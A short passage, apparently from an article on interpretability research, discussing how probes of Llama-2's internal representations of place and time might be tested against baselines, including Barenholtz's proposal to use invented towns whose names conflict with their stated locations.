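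Baselines built on letter fragments or word vectors can match a probe's score, but they cannot explain the results of interventions, such as why fixing one neuron's value changed the decade that Llama-2 predicted for a song. Barenholtz also suggests probing items whose described location or date conflicts with their names, such as an invented town with a French name that the prompt places in northern Kenya. If the probe put the town near Lodwar, the spelling of its name could not be the reason, but the word "Kenya" in the prompt might be.
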